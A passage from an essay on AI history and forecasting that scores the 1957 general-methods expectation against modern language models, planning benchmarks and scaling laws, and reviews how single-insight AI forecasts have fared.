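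Researchers later found that they could do without most of this assumption too. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google applied the transformer, a network design developed for language, to images. With about a million training images it did worse than the best convolutional networks, but with 300 million it did slightly better. The assumption had helped most when data were scarce. Brooks had expected that making a network learn this itself would increase the computation required by many orders of magnitude, but it did not.

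The objection about labels applies less to language models, since in ordinary text the next word serves as the label. But people still select the text, write many of the practice problems and decide what to reward.

Brooks also objected to how much data, money and power networks required. They could need billions of examples where a person needs a handful, only very large companies could afford to train them, and chips were no longer improving as quickly as they once had. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. This is a serious problem for Sutton's explanation, which relies on computation getting steadily cheaper. Since 2019 developers have obtained much of their additional computation by spending far more, and they cannot increase their spending indefinitely. Sutton himself now wants to reduce the power that AI needs. Sequoia Capital's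 *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Oak Lab, which the two men founded in 2026, aims to build a continually learning mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts.

### Sutton's doubts about language models

Many developers cited "The Bitter Lesson" to justify building ever larger language models, but Sutton disagreed that the models followed it. He told Patel in 2025 that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He argued that they will run out of text and that systems that learn from experience will then overtake them, as AlphaGo Zero overtook a program that had learned from human games.

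He also raised deeper objections. A model that predicts text, he argues, learns what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what will happen if it acts. The model gets no feedback in ordinary conversation on whether it has said the right thing, so in his view it has no real goal and cannot keep learning while in use. When it does apply its knowledge well to new situations, he credits the researchers who adjusted the system until it worked.

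Patel replied that human text gives a model a good starting point for learning from experience, because the model can then get some answers right and earn rewards. A model that wrote at random would face the combinatorial explosion. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10^47 possible answers only ten tokens long, so the model would practically never produce a correct proof or receive a reward to learn from. Go doesn't have this difficulty, because every game has a winner even if both sides play at random.

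Sutton answered that researchers could always start with human knowledge and add scalable methods later, but that in practice this had always turned out badly because they became attached to the knowledge. Later results in programming and mathematics count against him, because the models started from human text and then improved greatly through reinforcement learning. He regards mathematics as a special case, closer to planning than to learning how the physical world works. His objection that language models don't learn on the job is stronger, because their weights normally stay fixed while people use them.

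The two sides also disagree about what counts as human knowledge. In his essay, Sutton criticised researchers who wrote down how they thought a mind works. A language model uses a general method to learn from text that people wrote for other purposes, so nobody has to decide in advance which facts it will need. By that standard, language models are a success for general learning, even though they could not have learned nearly as much without centuries of human writing. Sutton seemed to accept part of this when he told Patel that the "weak methods have just totally won" the old contest between general principles and built-in knowledge.

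Sutton repeated his criticism at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, saying that researchers should not build what people have already discovered into AI systems, as Hu (2026) reported for The Paper. He presented a design called OaK, in which a program would learn from its own actions, observations and rewards, and set its own subproblems. He admitted that nobody could build it yet, and that artificial general intelligence might take another five, ten or even 20 years.

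### Tools, agent frameworks and tests

Language models now often work inside other software, such as agent frameworks that let a model run programs, search files, keep notes and divide a job among several copies of itself. If people have to design this software for each kind of task, the complete system may be less general than the model. The contest strategy of o1-ioi was specialised software of this kind.

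Other tools are as general as the model. A computer that runs code can test a program on any subject, and Lean can check a proof from any branch of mathematics. But Lean users rely on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that a large community has built. Alpöge's proof depends on Mathlib, and experts had carefully vetted the library's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib contains explicit knowledge of the kind Lenat wanted for common sense, though mathematics is much easier to state precisely than common sense is.

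Sutton considers such tests essential. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports a speech in which he described discovery as producing variations, evaluating them, and keeping the good ones. He argued that a model that only generates text lacks the evaluation step, so it may produce a good new idea and fail to recognise it. He accepted that AlphaProof and the programming agent Claude Code are capable of true discovery, because a proof checker or a program's tests can evaluate what they produce. Their method is generate-and-test, the simplest of Newell's weak methods, with a learned generator that produces far better candidates.

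How far these methods extend beyond mathematics and programming is uncertain. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, suggests that a model might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, expects the methods to work for anything that one can definitely test. The two views are compatible, because a computer can check thousands of attempted proofs but cannot test thousands of wedding plans by carrying them out. For tasks like wedding planning, developers can ask people to rate a model's plans or train another model to imitate those ratings, but both are less reliable than a proof checker.

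## The 1957 expectation scored claim by claim

The general-methods expectation combined five claims, some of which have held up much better than others. The table scores each against the record up to December 2026.

| Claim | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A few general methods suffice | Largely right, but with different methods | The same few training methods now produce models that work in most subjects |
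| The main method is search by means-ends analysis | Right about search, wrong about means-ends analysis | Search is still essential, but other ways of guiding it work better |
| Programs need little domain knowledge | Wrong for most subjects | It holds only where a short description contains everything that matters |
| People can write the methods down, without large-scale learning | Wrong | Nobody has built a broadly capable program this way |
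| It will take about ten years | Wrong | It took nearly 70 years to come close |

### Generality and the date

The first claim now has the best record of the five, though it looked like a failure by 1970. General language models prove open conjectures, write software and answer questions on almost any subject. Their developers rely mainly on next-token prediction, backpropagation, reinforcement learning, and generating candidate answers to test. Two of these are close to Newell's weak methods, since backpropagation is a form of hill climbing and the last is generate-and-test.

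The models are still weak at some tasks, especially spatial ones. *Planning with the Views* (2026) tested whether models could plan a series of camera movements to reach a given view. The best models could usually work out the effect of a short movement, but none reached the target view in more than 21.3 per cent of the tasks. On *Plan-Bench* (2026), a test of planning in physical scenes, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.0 for planning several steps ahead but only 56.4 for understanding space. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores may be out of date.

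The claim about time is hard to score because Simon gave ten years only for his four predictions and promised the rest in "a visible future". General models did not reach gold medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad until 2025, 68 years after his talk. If he also meant ten years for general intelligence, his estimate was too short by a factor of about seven.

### Would a faster computer have saved GPS?

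Suppose a blind search has b choices at each step and time to examine every chain of d steps, which means b^d chains. A computer F times as fast can examine F × b^d chains in the same time. The number of extra steps it can search is therefore:

log F / log b

With ten choices at each step, a computer a trillion times as fast gains only 12 steps.

The real gain since the 1960s is a little larger. GPS ran on the IBM 7090, among other machines. IBM's *7090 Data Processing System* (1959) gives its speed per second as 208,330 integer additions, 68,490 floating-point additions or 37,730 floating-point multiplications. Scientific programs use floating-point numbers. The Chinese supercomputer LineShine, which TOP500 (2026) ranked first, performed 2.198 × 10^18 floating-point operations a second on a standard test. That is between 10^13 and 6 × 10^13 times as fast, depending on which of IBM's figures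 one uses. With ten choices at each step, all three figures give 13 extra steps. About six of these come from faster processor cores, and the rest from having nearly 14 million of them. With 100 choices, the gain is only six steps.

That speed is enough for some problems of a fixed size. If LineShine could check one state per operation, which is a far too generous assumption, it would go through every state of Rubik's Cube in about 20 seconds. But researchers now test planning programs on tasks with as many as 477 blocks, which can be stacked in a single tower in more than 10^1,000 different orders.

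GPS did not search blindly, so the formula does not describe it exactly. For a selective search, b is the number of choices left after the heuristics rule out the rest. In the Tower of Hanoi, b was close to one, so GPS hardly needed a faster machine, but in the water jug puzzle GPS did little better than a blind search. A modern computer would have let GPS solve larger versions of the problems it could already solve, but would not have supplied better differences to guide its search.

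### What better heuristics add

If a heuristic can rule out eight of the ten choices at each step, a computer that can examine 10^13 chains can search 43 steps ahead instead of 13. Those 30 extra steps are more than blind search gained from 60 years of faster hardware.

*Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much automated planners have improved apart from gains in hardware. Like STRIPS, these programs have to work on any subject described to them formally. The researchers took 29 planners that had done well in the field's main competition between 1998 and 2023 and ran them all on the same modern processors, with 30 minutes for each task. They left out one family of planners because its 2008 entry had secretly relied on knowledge of particular subjects.

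| Year | Best planner up to then | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | BlackBox2 | 42 |
| 2000 | Fast Forward | 537 |
| 2008 | LAMA | 644 |
| 2011 | LAMA, new version | 781 |
| 2014 | Mercury | 819 |
| 2018 | Saarplan | 926 |
| 2023 | Levitron | 953 |

Fast Forward solved almost 13 times as many tasks as the best planner from two years earlier, without faster hardware. The comparison is somewhat biased against the planners of 1998, because the researchers made the tasks large enough to challenge modern planners. Some of the later progress came from combining methods. Saarplan is a collection of planners, and Levitron combines two.

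Fast Forward and many of its successors estimate how far a state is from the goal by solving a simplified problem in which operators add facts but never delete any. The three-block problem that defeated STRIPS shows why this helps. The goal is to have A on B and B on C, and the robot has just taken C off A, so all three blocks are on the table. If the robot puts A on B, the simplified problem needs two more steps, taking A off B and putting B on C. A doesn't have to be put back, because nothing is deleted and A still counts as being on B. If the robot puts B on C instead, only one more step is needed, so the planner correctly favors that move. STRIPS ignored deletions too, but this estimate covers the work left on all the goals together.

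In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested a similar estimate on three sets of tasks. The estimate's ranking of the tasks by difficulty correlated at 0.93 with their ranking by length of the shortest plan, where 1 is perfect agreement. A neural network they designed for the purpose reached 0.40. The tasks needed at most 12 steps, but the result shows that a general heuristic written by people can still beat a learned one.

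These estimates draw partly on means-ends analysis, since they depend on finding operators that supply what the present state lacks, but the planners use them to score states in a wider search. The planner in the collection that most resembles GPS is probably System R, from 2000, which works backwards and tries to achieve one goal at a time. It solved 269 tasks, half as many as Fast Forward. Its approach can still be excellent for problems that suit it. On one of the 42 kinds of task, it solved all 30 problems, while almost no other planner solved more than 20.

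Simon told a software engineering conference in 1984 that the systems that used this kind of search to write computer programs were "almost toy systems", according to *Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming* (2026).

### How language models do on planning tests

Automated planners still need someone to describe each task formally, as GPS did. Language models can now do part of this work. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six models goals that video game testers had written in everyday language. Every model correctly translated more than 92 per cent of them into a formal planning language.

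Models have also learned to make plans themselves. For several years researchers measured this with PlanBench, a collection of tasks such as stacking blocks and delivering packages, but it is now almost too easy. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved an average of 97 per cent of the tasks in four of PlanBench's task sets. GPT-5.4 did much worse by itself, but it solved every task in three of the four sets when used within a system that translated the tasks into a formal planning language.

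Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder tasks than PlanBench. PlanBench's block problems have at most five blocks and need no more than 16 steps, whereas theirs had up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps. They wrote 360 new tasks of eight kinds and gave each model one attempt per task, without tools. They then replaced every name in the tasks with a random string, so that the models could not use words like "drive" or "truck" as clues.

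| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a planner | 234 | 234 |

The best model slightly outperformed the best specialised planner, although nobody had given it differences, a table of connections or a heuristic. For the block problems, its plans often put every block on the table and then built the towers from the bottom. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished in seconds, while the models needed large clusters of specialised chips. Planners also keep a decisive advantage when the plan has to be the shortest possible.

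These results help locate the errors in the third and fourth claims. In formal planning, the problem description contains every relevant fact, and programs with hand-written methods and no domain knowledge are still among the best. AlphaZero also needed only the rules of its games, though it had to learn to play them well. In medicine or ordinary conversation, no short description contains everything that matters, and the programs that handle such subjects learned from enormous amounts of text.

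Adding hand-written methods to a language model has had mixed results. The formal planning language helped GPT-5.4 a great deal. But *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found no clear gain from procedures that made models search through alternatives or criticise their own plans, although the heavier procedures used 5 to 22 times as much text. The models it tested were older, and they also recognised fewer than 10 per cent of impossible tasks, a weakness that GPS had shown with the Königsberg bridges. *Embo-Harness* (2026) reports a similar result for robots controlled by newer models. Having the model divide each job into subtasks beforehand took longer and did not improve the results.

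### Two readings of today's models

On one reading, Newell and Simon were right that a few methods can serve for almost every subject, but wrong about learning, because a program has to learn what people tried to supply to GPS by hand. On the other reading, Feigenbaum was right that a program's power comes from its knowledge, though people don't have to enter that knowledge themselves, as he thought. A language model succeeds, on this view, because it has absorbed far more chemistry, law and everyday fact than any expert system contained.

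On both readings, learning was the missing part. They differ on how much of a model's success comes from general reasoning and how much from specific knowledge. To separate the effects of reasoning and knowledge, researchers need to change one while keeping the other fixed.

*BANGLAPLAN* (2026), a set of planning problems in Bangla, comes close to doing this. A model with 27 billion weights got 30.9 per cent of the answers right when it answered immediately and 80.3 per cent when it first reasoned step by step. Without such reasoning, increasing the model's size from two billion weights to 27 billion added only 27.6 percentage points. Because the larger model's stored knowledge was the same with and without step-by-step reasoning, this counts against Feigenbaum's view that the reasoning method is secondary. His defenders could reply that the model learned how to reason during training, and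 that this is also knowledge.

The tests with random names, by contrast, take away some of the knowledge a model could use. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks without meaningful names, which favours the first reading, but GPT-5 solved 53 fewer. Debnath and colleagues found a larger effect in another model, whose success at stacking blocks fell from 67.5 to 40.0 per cent when they renamed everything. But they limited its output to 2,048 tokens. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), successful solutions to block problems with meaningless names typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning. A model may therefore be able to make up for unfamiliar names if it has enough tokens to reason.

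Even with random names, Gemini often recognised four of the eight kinds of task from their structure and could then use what it had learned about them. It never recognised the other four, and on those it solved 134 tasks with random names, compared with 141 with the original names. This is the best evidence for general reasoning in these tests, but it comes from problems that state all the necessary facts, whereas a doctor needs medical knowledge to work out a drug's side effects.

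A better test would be to train two models in the same way, but leave one subject, such as organic chemistry, out of the text for one of them. Researchers could then give that model a good textbook and compare the two on new problems. If it soon did nearly as well as the other, that would support the first reading. If it remained far behind even with the textbook, that would support the second, because it would suggest that competence depends on a large store of specific knowledge that a model has to absorb in training. Researchers would need to repeat the test in several subjects, since the result could easily differ between geometry and medicine.

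## How forecasts resting on a single key insight have fared

The 1957 expectation was one of several AI forecasts that relied on a single idea. The table includes a forecast only if the forecaster named a particular idea as the key, made a claim that others could later check, and was working on the idea or funding it. This excludes journalists and outside critics.

| Idea | Claim | Made in | Outcome |
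|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic search | Simon and Newell: a computer chess champion and three other achievements within ten years | 1957 | All four missed the deadline |
| The perceptron | The US Navy: a machine that could read and write in about a year | 1958 | The machine learned to tell simple shapes and letters apart |
| Logic programming on parallel computers | Planners of the Fifth Generation: knowledge processing would be the main use of computers in the 1990s | 1982 | The machines worked, but the major applications ran on ordinary computers |
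| Common sense entered by hand | Lenat and Feigenbaum: human-level breadth and depth of knowledge by about 2007 | 1987 | Cyc never learned most of human knowledge by reading |
| A theory of the neocortex | Hawkins: useful prototypes within a few years, and later a complete solution by the end of 2019 | 2004 and 2014 | Prototypes appeared, but no generally intelligent machine |
| Larger language models | Kaplan and colleagues: errors in predicting text would keep falling as models, data and computation grew | 2020 | Largely right, but strong reasoning needed another kind of training |

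The perceptron case barely qualifies, because the claim comes from a newspaper's account of what the Navy expected, and Rosenblatt was more cautious. The claim about language models has no deadline, but anyone who trains a larger model can check it.

All six ideas had some merit. Modern systems still search, adjust weights and run in parallel, for example. The forecasters usually went wrong by thinking their idea was enough, or by misjudging how long the remaining work would take.

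### Hawkins's theory of the cortex

Jeff Hawkins designed the PalmPilot, a popular handheld computer, and his success in business let him pursue research on the brain. In 2002 he founded an institute to study the neocortex, which he considered the seat of intelligence. Two years later he and Blakeslee presented his theory to general readers in *On Intelligence*.

The neocortex has much the same structure everywhere, including in the regions for sight, hearing and touch. Hawkins concluded that every region uses the same algorithm, which stores sequences of patterns and uses them to predict what comes next. The regions form a hierarchy. When someone listens to a familiar song, a low region predicts each note. As long as its predictions are right, it passes up only a constant signal that stands for the whole song. It passes any unexpected note up to a higher region to be interpreted. Hawkins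 expected a wrong note in the right style to travel a short way up the hierarchy, and a sudden crash to travel further.

He proposed building an intelligent machine by connecting sensors to an artificial memory of this kind and training it through experience, without programming in facts or rules. He did not think hardware was a serious obstacle. If the human cortex has 32 trillion connections and each needs two bits, the total is 8 trillion bytes, or about 80 of the hard drives then found in personal computers. He expected the wiring to be harder, because one cell in the cortex may connect to five or ten thousand others.

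Hawkins made his forecast cautiously. He thought people might have useful prototypes within a few years if enough of them worked on the problem, and he hoped intelligent machines would be one of the hottest areas of technology within ten. He knew most neuroscientists expected slower progress. When he asked audiences at conferences how long a working theory of the cortex would take, only about 5 per cent said five to ten years.

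In 2005 he started a company, Numenta, to develop the theory. He was much less cautious at a conference in December 2014, where 33rd Square's *Jeff Hawkins Makes A Bold AI Claim* (2014) quotes him as saying of the work on the cortex, "We're going to finish this off in less than five years." He did not finish in that time, and between 2017 and 2019 he was still making major changes to the theory, which now held that many small parts of the cortex each learn complete models of objects.

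Hawkins's hope for the field came true almost on schedule, since AI was attracting great interest and investment by 2014. But the cause was neural networks trained by backpropagation, which owed little to his theory. Large language models then made prediction central to AI. The blog post *On Intelligence, Chapter by Chapter* (2026) concludes that Hawkins was right about what the brain does and almost certainly wrong about how to engineer a machine to do it. The conclusion about engineering is sound, but language models are weak evidence for the one about the brain, because they are built so differently from it. They do show that learning to predict can produce a great deal of intelligence.

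### What the scaling laws predicted

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how prediction improves with size. They trained networks with up to 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens of text. Their measure was the loss, which is the prediction error −log p averaged over many tokens. When they divided the available computation C between model size and data in the best way, the loss L followed a power law:

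L is proportional to C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computation therefore reduces the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much (2^20). The gains were slow but remarkably regular, and the exact shape of the network made little difference. Developers could expect a better model from a larger budget even if nobody had a new idea. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend ending, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

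This forecast was about predicting text. The broader claim, known as the scaling hypothesis, is that simple networks trained this way will develop increasingly general abilities as they grow. The writer Gwern Branwen argued for it at length in a 2020 essay.

Later in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 stayed close to the basic trend, though it had more than 100 times as many weights as the largest of these models. But some of the advice was wrong. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most additional computation for larger models, so that with ten times the computation, the model would be 5.4 times as large and trained on 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2 each. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, outperformed one with 280 billion that had used the same amount of computation.

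Hoffmann and colleagues also used a different formula, in which N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

*Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains the three terms. E is the loss of an ideal model, which is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited training. Nobody knows exactly how low E is for a given body of text. Researchers also don't agree on why the loss follows a power law, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025). The forecast therefore extended a trend without a settled theory of why it should continue.

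### What scaling needed besides size

A model that predicts text better does not necessarily reason much better. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same prediction loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, but scored 127 and 149 for general capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

Other evidence suggests that such additions account for a large share of recent progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity (e^L, where L is the loss), capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best of these models. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent, and Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading companies' private models.

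Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time developers turned to reasoning and reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that developers made several changes at about the same time. They used more reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning, and let them spend more computation on each answer. One of the report's four measures, which allowed models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

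Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, still regards prediction as the main source of intelligence. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. This agrees with Patel's argument that human text gives reinforcement learning its starting point. But GPT-4o and o3 show that harnessing that intelligence can make an enormous difference. The scaling hypothesis was wrong about reasoning if it means that prediction alone is enough. The broader claim that general learning methods improve with computation has held up very well, though it is easier to defend because it allows for methods that nobody had yet tried at scale.

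### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pachocki's post of 22 November 2026 also contains the best public record so far of how prediction has improved. It gives the loss of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

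The loss is an average of −log p, so when it falls by 0.156, the typical probability a model assigns to the correct token is multiplied by e^0.156, a rise of about 17 per cent. A fall of 0.022 raises it by about 2 per cent.

Between 2023 and late 2025, OpenAI's models hardly improved at prediction, while their capabilities rose quickly. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity despite being almost three years apart, and attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to reasoning and other post-training. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes this record as confirmation that pretraining has not reached its limit.

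OpenAI plotted loss against time, so the record does not directly test the 2020 power law, which relates loss to computation. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computation on the horizontal axis. If computation grew at a steady rate, the power law would predict slightly smaller improvements each year. The acceleration therefore suggests that OpenAI began using computation much faster, found better methods, or both.

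One possible cause of the fast rate is that AI now helps with the research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied all the research accumulated in that time at once. The timing fits, because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years' research. If gw's explanation is right, the fast rate may not last.

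The measurement has weaknesses too. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss may have produced the curve's shape. OpenAI admits that its set of test code was small, and the fast period covers less than a year. Even so, models were clearly still getting better at prediction six years after Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also shows loss falling over time at Anthropic, where Kaplan is now chief science officer.

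A loss curve also does not show which abilities will appear when. Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. The scaling laws were reliable partly because they forecast loss, which researchers could measure, and left open what a model with a given loss could do.

### Right, sufficient and on time

For a single-insight forecast to come true, the idea must be right, it must be nearly sufficient, and the work must be finished by the date given. Suppose an idea has a 0.5 chance of being right. If it is right, it has a 0.3 chance of being sufficient, and if it is both, there is a 0.3 chance that it will succeed in time. The chance of all three is:

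0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045

This is less than 5 per cent, although none of the three numbers looks especially low. Higher chances of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 still give only 24 per cent.

People who work on an idea tend to have much better evidence that it is right than that it is sufficient. Hawkins said in 2004 that his confidence came mostly from 25 years of interest in the brain, during which he had seen prediction gain influence in neuroscience. That was a reason to take his theory seriously, but weak evidence about how much work would remain once the theory was complete. Lenat likewise had good reasons to think programs needed common sense, but much less evidence that a million entries would be enough for them to learn the rest.

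### When multiplication misleads

The 4.5 per cent chance applies to one idea. If five independent ideas each have that chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.955^5, or about 21 per cent. With 20 ideas it is about 60 per cent, so one can doubt every individual forecast and still expect the field to succeed. In practice the ideas are not independent. If they all need faster computers, for instance, they may fail together for decades and then several may succeed at about the same time.

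An idea that is insufficient by itself can also succeed when combined with other methods. Scaling alone did not produce strong reasoning, but within five years of the 2020 paper OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason. Someone who forecast only that larger language models would be an important part of general AI could be right even if they were not sufficient.

The chances also have to be conditional. The 0.3 for sufficiency should be the chance that the idea is enough if it is right, which may be much higher than the chance one would give without knowing it is right. Using unconditional chances means multiplying numbers that are too low. Almost any event also looks unlikely if one divides it into enough steps. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A chance of one half at each stage gives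 less than 2 per cent, and Silver put the overall chance at about 2 per cent. Trump won. Yudkowsky later cited this case as an example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy.

### Few insights or many

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how many insights intelligence requires on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a small number of deep insights might be enough. He argued that only a few million years of evolution separate human brains from those of chimpanzees, yet only humans have built a civilisation. He thought a single project that found the right design might therefore improve very quickly and leave everyone else behind.

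Hanson thought that most of an intelligent system's power comes from its content, meaning a huge number of facts, skills and small tools that work well together. He compared this with economic growth, which depends on many innovations spread across many firms. Since no one group is likely to make most of the innovations, he expected progress to be broad and gradual. He also defended Lenat's decision to spend decades building Cyc's knowledge.

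In 2017, Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Robin Hanson, because a simple design had taken only days to surpass a long tradition of human play. Hanson replied that one success at a board game showed little about general intelligence. Language models are better evidence because they are much more general, and they support Yudkowsky's view that a general system needs few basic methods.

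They support Hanson in other ways. The models took their content from text by millions of people, and the lead has changed hands. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024) describes how OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024 and took it ahead of its rivals, until Anthropic sped up similarly in late 2025 and caught up, so neither company left the other far behind.

Progress within the basic method also came from many improvements. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's public methods and text collections. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The gains from data came from collecting more text and filtering it better, which is closer to Hanson's picture than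 to a single discovery. But the experiments were small, and Patel and Han think the design improvements mattered mainly because they made much larger training runs possible.

The dispute was about both whether a few general methods can produce broad abilities and how much work it takes to make those methods work well. A few methods can be enough, but making them work well still takes thousands of smaller improvements. A forecaster who considers only the methods will probably expect success too soon.

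### Forecasts that one missing ingredient would block progress

Researchers have also been too confident that AI could not advance far without one particular ingredient. Hawkins made two such claims in 2004, in the same book as his optimistic forecast.

Hawkins wrote that unless researchers first understood what the brain does, simple neural networks would be no more successful than earlier programs at creating intelligent machines. Within about 20 years, neural networks could converse, write software and prove theorems, although neuroscientists still had no agreed theory of the cortex. Today's networks are much larger, and Hawkins could reply that they are not simple, but their designers did not need the theory he considered essential.

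Hawkins also claimed that a machine could converse like a person on all matters, and so pass the Turing test, only if it had most of a person's experiences and emotions and lived a humanlike life. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, asked judges to hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a particular personality. Five minutes of conversation is a weaker test than conversation on all matters, but the model had learned from what people wrote about their lives without living a human life itself, a possibility Hawkins did not consider.

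Others made the same kind of mistake. Minsky and Papert suspected in 1971 that small adjustments could never train networks with several layers, and in 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum dismissed the hope that a big enough neural net would suffice. All four had identified real weaknesses in the systems of their time. But showing that an ingredient is necessary requires ruling out every way of managing without it, including ways nobody has thought of yet. Predicting that every alternative will fail is therefore risky, for the same reason that a single idea is unlikely to succeed.

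Some claims about missing ingredients are well founded. Minsky and Papert proved exactly what a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights cannot compute, and no later success has contradicted them. Their proof covers a precisely defined class of machines, unlike the failed claims, which covered every machine anyone might build.

### Reviews of past forecasts

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published an analysis of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, and experts and non-experts showed much the same pattern, which suggests that experts had little special knowledge of the date. In 2014 the two published a closer study with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of five well-known predictions and arguments, including Dreyfus's critique, and concluded that forecasters were generally overconfident.

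Their collection does not show how often single-insight forecasts fail, because they did not sort the predictions by the ideas behind them. Many of the predicted dates were also still in the future when they wrote. A 2005 forecast that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, for example, pointed to 2020 to 2030, which looks much more reasonable now than it did in 2012.

Muehlhauser's 2016 review relied on close reading instead of counting. He concluded that optimism about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerated it, and that after about 1973 few experts expected human-level AI within a few decades. Close reading let him correct misquotations and restore the context of claims, which is impossible with only a large collection of dates. But he concentrated on well-known forecasts, so his review cannot provide a failure rate either.

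The table at the start of this section has the same problem. Five of its six forecasts failed, but people remember these five largely because they failed publicly. When an idea succeeds, it becomes ordinary engineering, and few people look up who predicted its success. Suppose researchers made 100 single-insight forecasts and 30 came true. If historians recorded half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, readers would find 35 failures and three successes and conclude that 92 per cent had failed, when the true figure was 70 per cent.

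The bias could also run the other way, since most of the hopeful claims that obscure researchers made about failed ideas have been forgotten. To estimate the real rate, someone would have to choose a set of old conference papers or grant proposals without knowing how the ideas turned out, then score every forecast in them.
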